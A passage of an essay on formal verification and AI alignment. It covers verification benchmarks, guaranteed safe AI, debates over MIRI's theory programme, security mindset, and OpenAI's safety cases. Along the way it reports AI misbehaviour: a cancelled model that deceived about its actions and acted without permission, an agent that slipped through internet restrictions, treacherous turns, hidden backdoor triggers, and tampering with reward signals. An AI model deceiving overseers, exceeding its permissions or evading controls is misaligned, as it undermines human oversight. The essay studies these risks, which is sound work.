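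The safeNLP benchmark comes closer to what people want from a chatbot. Its designers took sentences, such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, and generated paraphrases of each. They used a language model to turn every paraphrase into a point in a 30-dimensional space, then drew a box around the points for each sentence. Verifiers try to prove that a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies every point in a box correctly. The proof does not cover the language model, and a paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box.

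### Who checks the verifiers

The word "proved" also means less here than it did for seL4, where the Isabelle theorem prover checked every step. The organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem. When tools disagree, a claim of proof is accepted unless a tool that reports a violation can produce an input that causes it. To catch false claims, one benchmark includes violations that the standard searches are likely to miss.

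Verifiers make mistakes. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Many verifiers also treat arithmetic on real numbers as exact, but computers round, so an input very close to the boundary can satisfy a property on one machine and violate it on another. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Lean's recent faults suggest that this program should be checked too.

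### Guaranteed safe AI

Keeping a label stable is a modest aim. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their effects on the outside world. The guarantee would have three components:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
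- a *verifier*, which produces evidence that people can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The level-crossing proof had the same components. The six transitions were its world model, the rule about trains and barriers was its specification, and the induction was its verifier. In the proposal, the guarantee can also be an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound which becomes more accurate with more computing time.

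Dalrymple and colleagues want such guarantees because testers can miss serious faults. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also hide a trigger in a network, and testers would find it about as hard to discover as a cryptographic key. A system that can recognise a test might behave well only during tests.

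They are a little generous to testing when they say that a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once in a million miles. By the 3/*t* rule, that record shows only, at 95% confidence, that the car has fewer than about three failures per million miles on average.

They suggest obtaining a specification by formally defining harm and causation, then forbidding actions that might plausibly cause a person harm. They acknowledge that neither term is easy to formalise in general. Developers could also define harm separately for each use, learn specifications from data, or use several specifications at once to rely less on any one definition. Ideally, society would decide how much risk to accept.

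The world model is at least as hard to obtain. It has to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where possible, overestimate what could happen. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a survey of research priorities drafted by a committee that included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, lists two approaches: building probabilistic models of cause and effect, or simplifying physical laws in ways that never leave out a possible outcome. It calls such models "challenging to construct".

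The quadcopter in the competition is a small example of the problem. Verifiers try to prove that its controller always brings it back towards a steady state. The equations of flight are hard for these tools to handle, so the designers trained a second small network to imitate the equations. A proof therefore shows that the controller can stabilise the imitation. Someone still has to measure how closely the imitation matches a real aircraft, just as someone at Norwich Road had to know about leaves on the rails.

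Verification would be easier if developers could replace the network with ordinary code. The *Singapore Consensus* describes extracting the method a network has learned and rewriting it as code that engineers could then prove correct. This can't work for everything a network has learned, just as a physicist could write a program for a rocket-steering method she had discovered but couldn't write down exactly how she recognises her mother.

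### The British programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded this line of work through a programme called Safeguarded AI. Dalrymple (2023) made the case for it in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the founding document for the field. The plan was to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs so that engineers could certify AI systems that act in the physical world. Dalrymple wrote that people could eventually build auditable models that "comprehensively capture" the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends.

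Such a model would be far more ambitious than any in this record. Boeing and its regulator, for example, did not correctly describe how trained pilots would respond to one faulty sensor. Dalrymple conceded that verifying fully general AI may be impossible. He proposed instead using such AI to help write specifications for particular tasks, and then to find solutions that engineers could certify. He noted that fewer than 0.4% of papers at the leading AI conferences mentioned proof or similar methods, so the approach had received little effort.

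In August 2026 ARIA moved this work into a broader field called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to its note on Dalrymple's document, the original beliefs still hold, the remit continues in full and no active funding was affected. The reorganisation is therefore not evidence that ARIA has abandoned the approach, nor is it evidence of technical success.

### What present methods can do for frontier systems

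The *Singapore Consensus* concluded in 2025 that, with current models and methods, these techniques could not give strong assurance about the behavior of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the conference that discussed the draft, and the contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Dalrymple was also a contributor, and Bengio, Russell and Tegmark had been his co-authors on the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. The conclusion is more credible because some of the people behind it want the approach to succeed.

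*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of an American workshop organised by the computer scientist Rajeev Alur, argues that formal verification scales badly to large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these usually have no mathematical form. For example, "never drive above the speed limit" is easy to formalise, but "avoid harm" is not. In their report, the organisers of the 2026 competition still called neural-network verification an open problem "despite significant efforts".

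In 2026 leading developers learned of unauthorised actions by their models from incidents during testing.

### A claimed limit on all verification

Faster computers and better tools may raise some of these limits, but Hasan (2026) claims in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* to have found a limit that they can't raise.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols *x*, written *K*(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A short program can print a million zeros, so their complexity is low. For a million random digits, the shortest program is almost certainly about as long as the digits themselves.

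Hasan treats one interaction with an AI system as a string *x* that contains the input, the output and the policy the system should follow. *P*(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. The theorem says that for any sound system of proof, once *n* is large enough, nobody can use that system to prove a statement of the form

*P*(*x*) ∧ *K*(*x*) > *n*

To see why, suppose someone could prove such a statement with *n* equal to a million. We could then write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one of this kind, then prints the *x* in that proof. That program might be only 10,000 bits long. Since it prints *x*, the complexity of *x* is at most 10,000, which contradicts the proof that it exceeds a million.

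This argument is correct, and Gregory Chaitin published the essential idea in 1974. But the contradiction comes entirely from the part about complexity, so we could replace *P*(*x*) with any other statement.

Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. That doesn't follow, because certifying compliance requires a proof of *P*(*x*), not a proof of anything about *K*(*x*). Consider a random number with a trillion digits, the last of which is 4. We may have no way to prove that the number lacks a short description, but we can easily prove that it is even. Similarly, if the policy requires a car to keep a minimum stopping distance, a program can check each decision by arithmetic, however complicated the scene.

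The conclusion also conflicts with Hasan's own suggestion that each output should carry a proof that it complies. The paper defines certification as the existence of such a proof, so if some compliant outputs could never be certified, they would have no proof to carry.

A related limit, known to logicians since the 1930s, is that no single sound proof system can prove every true statement of the form "this program never halts". But an engineer needs a proof about only one system, and she can choose a design that makes the proof easier, as the seL4 team did when it avoided several features of C. The limit doesn't apply to the rectified networks that Katz and colleagues studied, because a program with enough time can always determine whether such a network has the property being checked.

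### When AI systems write the proofs

Proving software correct used to be expensive mainly because of the human labour involved, and AI systems now supply much of that labour. AI agents produced the verified version of zlib and, in 2026, the 6.5 million lines of proof about Signal's machine code. At the seL4 team's pace, writing that many lines would have taken several hundred person-years. The reduction in human labour is large enough to matter, even though the number of lines is a crude measure of a proof's difficulty.

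AI systems can write the verifiers as well. Two people built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, over two months using Anthropic's Claude Code. It scored 97% of α,β-CROWN's points total in the main track, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. One of its creators, Stanley Bak, was also an organiser of the competition and had long experience of building verifiers, so a beginner might not do as well with the same tools.

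*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI coding agents will make formal verification practical for much more of the infrastructure around AI systems. The experts consulted for the paper ranked such verification ninth in importance among priorities for AI security. The paper discloses that one author co-founded a company that could benefit from the recommendation.

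Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. An AI system can draft a specification too, but someone has to judge whether it describes what people want. *Science of Safe AI* gives the example of a robot that spills water. In a laboratory this is a nuisance, but in the home of someone who needs help to move around, it could cause a serious fall. A specification that treats the two spills alike will be wrong in one of those places, even if the robot is proved to meet it. The same problem arises if the proof relies on a world model that leaves out the person.

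One way to reduce this difficulty is to prove something about the computers around an AI system instead of the system itself. Gekker and colleagues suggest network equipment with a proved limit on how much data an AI agent can upload. If a model's parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes and the only connection to the outside can carry at most one gigabyte a day (both numbers are invented), copying the model out would take at least 1,000 days. The proof doesn't require knowing the model's goals or how it works, just as the seL4 proof holds whatever the programs running on the kernel do.

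Gekker and colleagues also consider this kind of guarantee more independent than one AI agent's review of another, since agents trained on similar data may share blind spots. But the guarantee covers only what engineers can define in advance. A limit of one gigabyte a day on outgoing data would stop a model's parameters from leaving quickly, but not a two-line message that tricks an employee into running a harmful program.

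## The argument over what carries over to AI alignment

A proved limit on the data an AI system can send out holds whatever goals the system has. Alignment researchers want a system whose goals people can trust in situations nobody planned for, which is harder to achieve. They disagree about whether the history of engineering shows how to do this, partly because they often fail to distinguish two uses of mathematics. Theory can guide a design, as Bode's integral could have guided the teams that worked on the X-29. A proof can also certify a finished product, as it did for the seL4 kernel. It is therefore consistent to believe both that AI developers badly need better theory and that nobody will ever prove a powerful AI system safe.

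### Learning from failure

Boilermakers and aircraft designers could learn from failures because people survived to study them. Researchers at MIRI doubt that developers of very capable AI systems can count on this, so they want the theory before the systems are built. In *MIRI's Approach* (2015), Nate Soares, who ran the organisation at the time, illustrates this concern with a 2002 experiment. Bird and Layzell used a program that imitates evolution to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design left out the capacitors that human designers rely on. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, so it would have failed in a room without a computer.

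Soares points out that tests on a simulated board would have missed this if the people who built the simulation had not thought of radio. Ariane 5's engineers had the same problem when they replaced the real guidance units with software models. Soares considers extensive testing essential but not sufficient for a system smarter than people.

Soares also uses chess to show what theory can contribute. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly if it had enough time to examine every line of play. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion decades later, didn't examine every line, but its programmers relied on the ideas of game trees and search. Soares wants a similar theory for AI, describing an ideal program that nobody would run but that would help programmers understand what their practical program was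 approximating.

MIRI's interest in proof came partly from a worry about AI systems that rewrite their own code. If each rewrite had, say, an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the system's goals, the chance that the goals would survive a thousand rewrites would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. MIRI quotes a 2005 message in which its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains that proofs might help because their steps have no independent ways of failing. If the logic is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

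But every step relies on the same proof checker and the same definition of the goals. A fault in the checker, like those found in Lean in 2026, could let a bad rewrite through at any point, and a mistake in the definition would survive every rewrite. MIRI suggested that developers might prove things only about the top layer of control. It never claimed that proofs would remove all doubt or that anyone had to verify a whole AI system.

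Daniel Dewey, who led technical AI safety research at the funder Open Philanthropy, reviewed this programme in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017). MIRI aimed for a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. Dewey agreed that people might lose the ability to intervene in some advanced systems, and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It had inspired two accomplished researchers, but he knew of no one who had applied it to a real system.

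Dewey estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of MIRI's theory would significantly help developers build aligned AI. He still wanted the work to continue at roughly its existing scale, since few others would do it.

Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already had, and that Shannon, Turing and Bayes were better precedents. He had earlier cited the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from large collections of hand-written rules. Judea Pearl and others then developed a theory of probabilistic networks, which replaced a whole class of improvised solutions. Jacob Cannell, a critic of MIRI's approach, answered that these networks took over only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis. Hand-written systems survived in robotics, vision and speech until neural networks began to replace them.

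The later success of neural networks supports Cannell's account of how AI became capable. It doesn't settle the argument, because Soares was talking about reliability, and the researchers who train the most capable networks still can't explain in detail why those networks behave as they do.

Dewey preferred to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an approach he took largely from the researcher Paul Christiano. If a lack of theory left dangerous gaps, he expected early systems to fail in at least some informative ways that researchers looking for such problems could notice. In its 2023 statement on safety, Anthropic similarly argued that developers can't easily plan in advance how to detect and correct safety problems, so they need to work on them by repeated experiment. It added that some of these problems may appear only in large models.

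One commenter thought Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that his was concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code, and that many of its difficulties would also arise for MIRI.

Dewey conceded that one kind of failure would give no early warning. In a *treacherous turn*, an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating without risk to itself. Cannell had proposed testing a population of a hundred childlike AI systems and developing the safest ones further, but a treacherous system would pass that test. De Havilland's test cabin also passed for reasons that did not apply in service, although no deception was involved.

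Developers have since learned from some early failures. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes how OpenAI cancelled a model's release in September 2026 after internal tests showed that it was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Dewey could count this as the kind of warning he expected, but Soares had expected it too. In his reply to Dewey, Soares wrote that a serious design flaw would most likely stop a system from working, and that another likely result was misalignment obvious enough for developers to know they shouldn't deploy it. The cancelled release therefore doesn't help us choose between them, because they disagree about the failures that testers would not see.

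### Writing down what to prove

Soares asks how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. The goal is simple and computing power is no obstacle, but he argues that nobody knows how to write the program.

One brute-force method for a related problem has a computer consider every possible program, up to some length, as an explanation of what it observes. The computer discards the programs that don't fit, gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and uses them to predict which actions will earn the highest score. It then takes those actions. This works if the score comes from a box that the computer can't tamper with. If the computer can open the box, the plan that scores highest is probably to do so and alter the score.

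To make diamond without such a score, the system has to search its own model of the world for carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the brute-force explanations are arbitrary programs, and nothing in them is labeled "carbon". Even if someone added the label, it would have to keep referring to the same material after the system's model came to include the smaller particles that make up atoms. One commenter thought the assumption of unlimited computing power had created part of this puzzle. A real system would switch between several rough models and never have a single true one, though developers would still have to make sure that "carbon" meant the same thing in each.

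Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro are more optimistic. In 2023 they argued that proof is the only sure way to control very powerful AI. In their scheme, people write a precise specification, and an AI system produces a design and a proof that the design meets the specification. A simple program then checks the proof. People don't have to trust the AI system or the country whose computers ran it, because the checker would reject a false proof.

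Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that nobody would obtain strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. He expected, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of that behavior over short periods. He pointed out that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base such proofs.

Omohundro replied by pointing to the world's roughly five million bridges. Engineers design new ones with confidence by following rules whose limits they know. He proposed writing those rules in Lean, so that a machine could check that an AI system's design obeyed them. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. An engineer who wanted it to fall could probably follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules left out. Such gaps can be dangerous even when the engineer means well. A machine-checked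 proof that the Tacoma Narrows Bridge met the static rules of its day would not have made it any safer in the wind.

Omohundro agreed that present engineering rules would not withstand a powerful adversary, and saw this as a reason to prove more. He cited the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed in 2024 after a container ship lost power and hit it, killing six people. Another participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power, since the basic physics is far too complicated to calculate, and a proof from a circuit diagram is trivial because it assumes that the power supply never fails. Omohundro replied that nobody can prevent physical failures, but that engineers can bound their probability and limit the damage. This is a reasonable aim, but it faces the same problem as nuclear risk analysis, because a bound covers only the causes that someone included.

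The two sides also argued about physics. Omohundro said that physicists already have a complete theory of everything that happens in ordinary life. Even if he is right, engineers can't use that theory directly. A critic observed that nobody could work out how water freezes under pressure from the fundamental equations without first seeing experimental results. The models that engineers use depend on measurements, which a proof can't supply.

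In one example from the exchange, a programmer can prove that a program resists a wide class of attacks, because the proof concerns the program itself, but probably can't prove that the program will never harm anything else. The program might send a harmless-looking series of requests to somebody's database server and trigger an unknown bug there. To exclude this, the proof would need a description of every system the program might ever contact, including undiscovered faults. A proof about the effects of a piece of DNA on human biology would be harder still.

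When someone asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like a human brain would always act safely, he said that his focus was on protecting infrastructure. He wanted software without security holes and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. His critics objected much less to this goal. One pointed out that it would be a partial defence at best, because a hostile AI system might build its own infrastructure elsewhere. Omohundro acknowledged that the years before everyone adopted proved systems would be the most dangerous.

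Christiano doubts that developers need an exact specification. In a passage that Dewey quotes, he says it takes only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that they don't want to be killed. He pictures the correct interpretation of human wishes at the centre of a huge crater of good-enough interpretations. A system that lands anywhere in the crater, he argues, will ask its users what to do and won't manipulate them, and their answers will move it towards the centre. This doesn't apply to a train controller, because a slightly wrong rule about the doors will not correct itself. But Christiano's argument holds only if the system keeps asking and its users can judge what it proposes.

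*From barriers to alignment to the first formal corrigibility* summarises two papers for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI and approaches alignment through theorems. One of the papers proves lower bounds on how hard alignment is, even in favourable cases. As a simple illustration of such a bound, a developer needs log₂ *M* bits of information to single out one of *M* equally likely possibilities, or about 20 bits for a million.

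One reader suggested that a model has already learned about human values from its training text, so developers need only point to the right part of what it knows. The reply was that training must then have resolved the same ambiguity, so the bound applies at whatever stage the information is supplied. The reader agreed but noted that training on 30 trillion pieces of text supplies about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store, and that some bits are much easier to obtain than others. The disagreement is mostly about how hard it is to obtain the information developers need, while the theorem gives only the amount.

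### Whether there is an adversary

Rare faults matter much more if something is looking for them. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion (the number is invented). A million ordinary inputs have only about a 0.1% chance of including a bad one. But an attacker who can search for a bad input needs to find it only once and can then reuse it.

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that AI developers need what specialists call a *security mindset*. He contrasted it with "ordinary paranoia", in which a designer thinks of attacks and blocks each one. Such a designer might encrypt a password file, but must then assume that nobody steals the key. A better designer avoids that assumption by storing only a scrambled form of each password that nobody can easily reverse. Yudkowsky wanted developers to shorten the list of things that must be true for a system to be safe. Murray and van Oorschot similarly tell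 evaluators to concentrate on a proof's assumptions.

Ben Pace applied the idea to machine learning in *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* (2019). A machine with a small flaw normally works badly or breaks. But if developers get a powerful system's goals slightly wrong in training, they may have created the attacker themselves. Pace compares this to a bridge that looks for its own weaknesses, hides them from the engineers until it can bring itself down, and then attacks other bridges.

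He uses a prison to explain why a partial view inside such a system might not help. If the staff watch one office block, the prisoners who work there will behave, but those who want to dig a tunnel can dig it in the next block. The staff get more useful work done without making the prison more secure. Similarly, a developer who understands part of a network might only move the dangerous reasoning to a part that nobody understands.

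Pace contrasts this with the view of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, who said that competent developers would have a way to correct a system's objective when it led to bad behavior. Correcting faults as they appear works well enough if the faults are accidental, but it can fail against a strong attacker. For example, by the time the owners of a government network notice an intrusion, the intruder is already inside.

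Rohin Shah, whose earlier comments had prompted the essay, thought developers should try to avoid creating a strong adversary. Developers might solve alignment for a small increase in intelligence and use the resulting system to help design the next, people's abilities might grow along with their machines', or developers might agree not to build certain systems. He argued that any of these would be a better aim because security is so difficult. Developers would still need very low failure rates, but they would be dealing with accidents instead of attacks. He added that his view assumed gradual progress and that a sudden jump in capability would make him much less optimistic.

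Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky didn't think it would be easy to avoid building an adversary. He wanted methods that would still work if developers built a far more powerful system than they intended.

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Quintin Pope objected to comparing AI alignment with computer security at all. He noted that neural networks often keep working after changes that would ruin ordinary software, such as swapping some of their internal layers, and that training a network doesn't normally involve an intelligent opponent trying to defeat the developers.

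Pope's point about robustness is weaker than it first appears, because a system that tolerates random changes may not tolerate hostile ones. An image classifier can usually handle random noise in a photograph, yet a tiny change chosen by an attacker may fool it completely. His point about the missing opponent is more important, because it is an objection to Pace's assumption that training might produce one.

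An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 gives Pace some support. According to press reports that Mowshowitz quotes, an AI agent used a gap in the company's internet restrictions to ask a public chatbot a question. An agent trying to finish a task can evidently find a gap in its developers' defences without any human attacker. But the incident doesn't show that the agent had a lasting plan against its developers, which Pace's bridge comparison requires. A developer who accepts Pope's view of training could still conclude that the restrictions on an AI system have to withstand a determined search for gaps.

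### Design mistakes that outlast bugs

In his reply to Dewey, Soares compared the mistakes that worry him to a decision made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C. They could indicate where a piece of text ends by storing its length in front of it or by putting a zero byte after the last character. They chose the zero, which takes only one byte however long the text is.

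A program that copies text in C therefore keeps copying until it reaches a zero byte. If the text has 40 characters and the program has reserved 16 bytes for the copy, it writes 41 bytes, including the zero, and the last 25 overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved space. An attacker who controls the text can choose what goes there. Soares notes that the decision to end text with a zero was still a major source of vulnerabilities decades later. Programmers have fixed many errors of this kind, but by the time they understood the harm, too much software depended on the convention for anyone to change it.

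The alternative had risks too. The library lean-zip read a length from the front of an archive and used it without checking it, so a false length could make the program run out of memory. Programmers still have to check the length. That is easy when the program stores the length, but the C convention makes the check awkward enough that they often leave it out.

Soares thinks AI designers could make comparable choices early on without noticing and leave their successors with systems that are extremely difficult to align. He isn't especially worried about bugs. He wrote that any large software product will have plenty of trivial flaws, and that he didn't expect an artificial general intelligence's code to need to be "literally bug-free or literally proven-safe" to be worth running.

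This is hard to reconcile with MIRI's 2013 slogan that a system nobody has proved correct definitely won't work. The two are consistent only if the slogan refers to proofs about parts of a system's internal structure, as some of MIRI's footnotes suggest. Either way, Soares wanted theory that would guide the design, not the proof of safety that critics attack MIRI for demanding.

Kaj Sotala, another commenter on the review, gave an example of theory used in this way. When several processes share the same data, they can easily corrupt it or wait for each other forever. Computer scientists developed *temporal logic* to state what should happen instead. For example,

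□(request → ◇access)

means that whenever a process asks for a resource, it eventually gets it. The formula leaves out most of what matters about the program, including its speed and its appearance on the screen. But a programmer who has written it down knows what to aim for before writing any code.

Dewey asked MIRI which failures its research would prevent. MIRI's staff listed some they thought were predictable. A system might pursue a measure that matches its developers' wishes only while the system is weak, or it might have an incentive to mislead its programmers. But they said individual research problems don't usually correspond to individual failures, and that they expected better general understanding to help with many at once.

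That answer weakens the comparison with C. A critic of C's text format in 1972 could have named both the bad choice and the better one. MIRI's staff described the kinds of trouble a bad design might cause, but didn't identify a particular choice in existing AI systems that developers should reverse. They may still be right that such choices exist, since few people in 1972 foresaw how much harm the zero byte would cause.

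### Looking back in 2026

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *What just happened?* (2026) that the alignment community planned to make alignment advance faster than AI capabilities but has mostly done the opposite. A sequel argues that "pragmatic" alignment research, done on the most advanced models, helped three leading companies push towards artificial general intelligence in the name of safety.

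If Ngo is right, learning by experiment carries a risk that Dewey's review left out. Researchers who study the most capable systems may also help make them more capable, and so bring forward the point at which failures are no longer survivable. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* quotes his list of mistakes that he believes people are repeating, including alignment research that closely resembles capabilities work and too much trust in Anthropic.

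Several commenters disagreed. One thought capabilities had been easier to improve than alignment, so it wasn't clear that anyone had a better option. Another credited Anthropic with alignment work that a different company in its place would not have done.

Ngo also defends MIRI's theoretical programme. Before Newton, he argues, people would have thought the physical world too complicated for a law as simple as *F* = *ma*, and people today might be making the same mistake about intelligence. He also argues that MIRI's plan could fail without doing much harm, because its first step was to develop a theory instead of spending money and computing power on systems that nobody understood. Wei Dai replied that the plan was far from harmless, because MIRI had for years intended to build a self-improving AI with a small team. An early contributor to the theory, whose result MIRI's researchers had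 built on, called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" with little connection to the AI systems companies are now developing.

Newton's success is weak evidence of how often a search for a simple law succeeds, since people tend to forget the fields in which the search failed. Ngo himself accepts that some fields have remained messy. His point about graceful failure is stronger, because a theory that never works does little damage. But it also doesn't make dangerous systems safe, and other people kept building them while MIRI worked.

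Other writers in 2026 saw more progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that, on several measures, models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* compares AI safety with past engineering projects by person-years of work, and concludes that it is probably harder than steam engines were but less hard than the Apollo programme. Its author guesses that researchers have done 10% to 20% of the work and are not on course to finish in time. The comparison measures only effort, and engineers did much of their work on steam after boilers had exploded, so it doesn't show whether people could do the same amount of work on AI before a serious failure.

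### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier *reinforcement learning* run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out actions and a score rewards the successful ones. Ideally, the documents would amount to *safety cases*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and that safety-critical industries have long used them.

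A safety case can include a proof but does not need one. A theorem about the kernel that isolates a model from the internet could support one step of the argument, and test results or records of earlier incidents could support others. The safety case must also explain how the evidence supports the claim, and writing out that explanation ought to expose assumptions like the one about Ariane 5's trajectory.

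*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI's reviews would work. Each case would cover how developers train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. Someone from another team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would then review the case, and any one of them could stop the run. Training would also pause automatically if staff failed to respond to a high-priority alarm in time. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish what its investigators found.

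The compulsory dissent is a good idea. Someone assigned to attack the Comet committee's reasoning might have asked why it looked for fatigue mainly in the wing. But the reviewers would all work for a company with a strong interest in finishing the run. AECL's own safety analysis of the Therac-25 was also structured, but nobody had justified its numbers.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult, because new behavior emerges at each level of capability. When a model can do things its predecessors couldn't, its developers have no long record of similar systems to rely on, as was the case with Downer's reactors.

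Mowshowitz was unsure whether the proposal would be enough, but thought it would greatly improve on existing practice if OpenAI implemented all of it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI announced that it had introduced safety cases and was requiring stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It said these requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, then proposed that all developers should have to show that they have adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed levels of capability. They argued that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. At the first level, developers would have to show that they can still monitor what their models are doing. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για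 την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal, says that Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the requirement.

To define the levels, they favoured *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other evaluations. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, then over *N* words

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) ∑ ln *p*ᵢ)

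A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model has a lower perplexity. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI published the figures for its own models but calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't check them.
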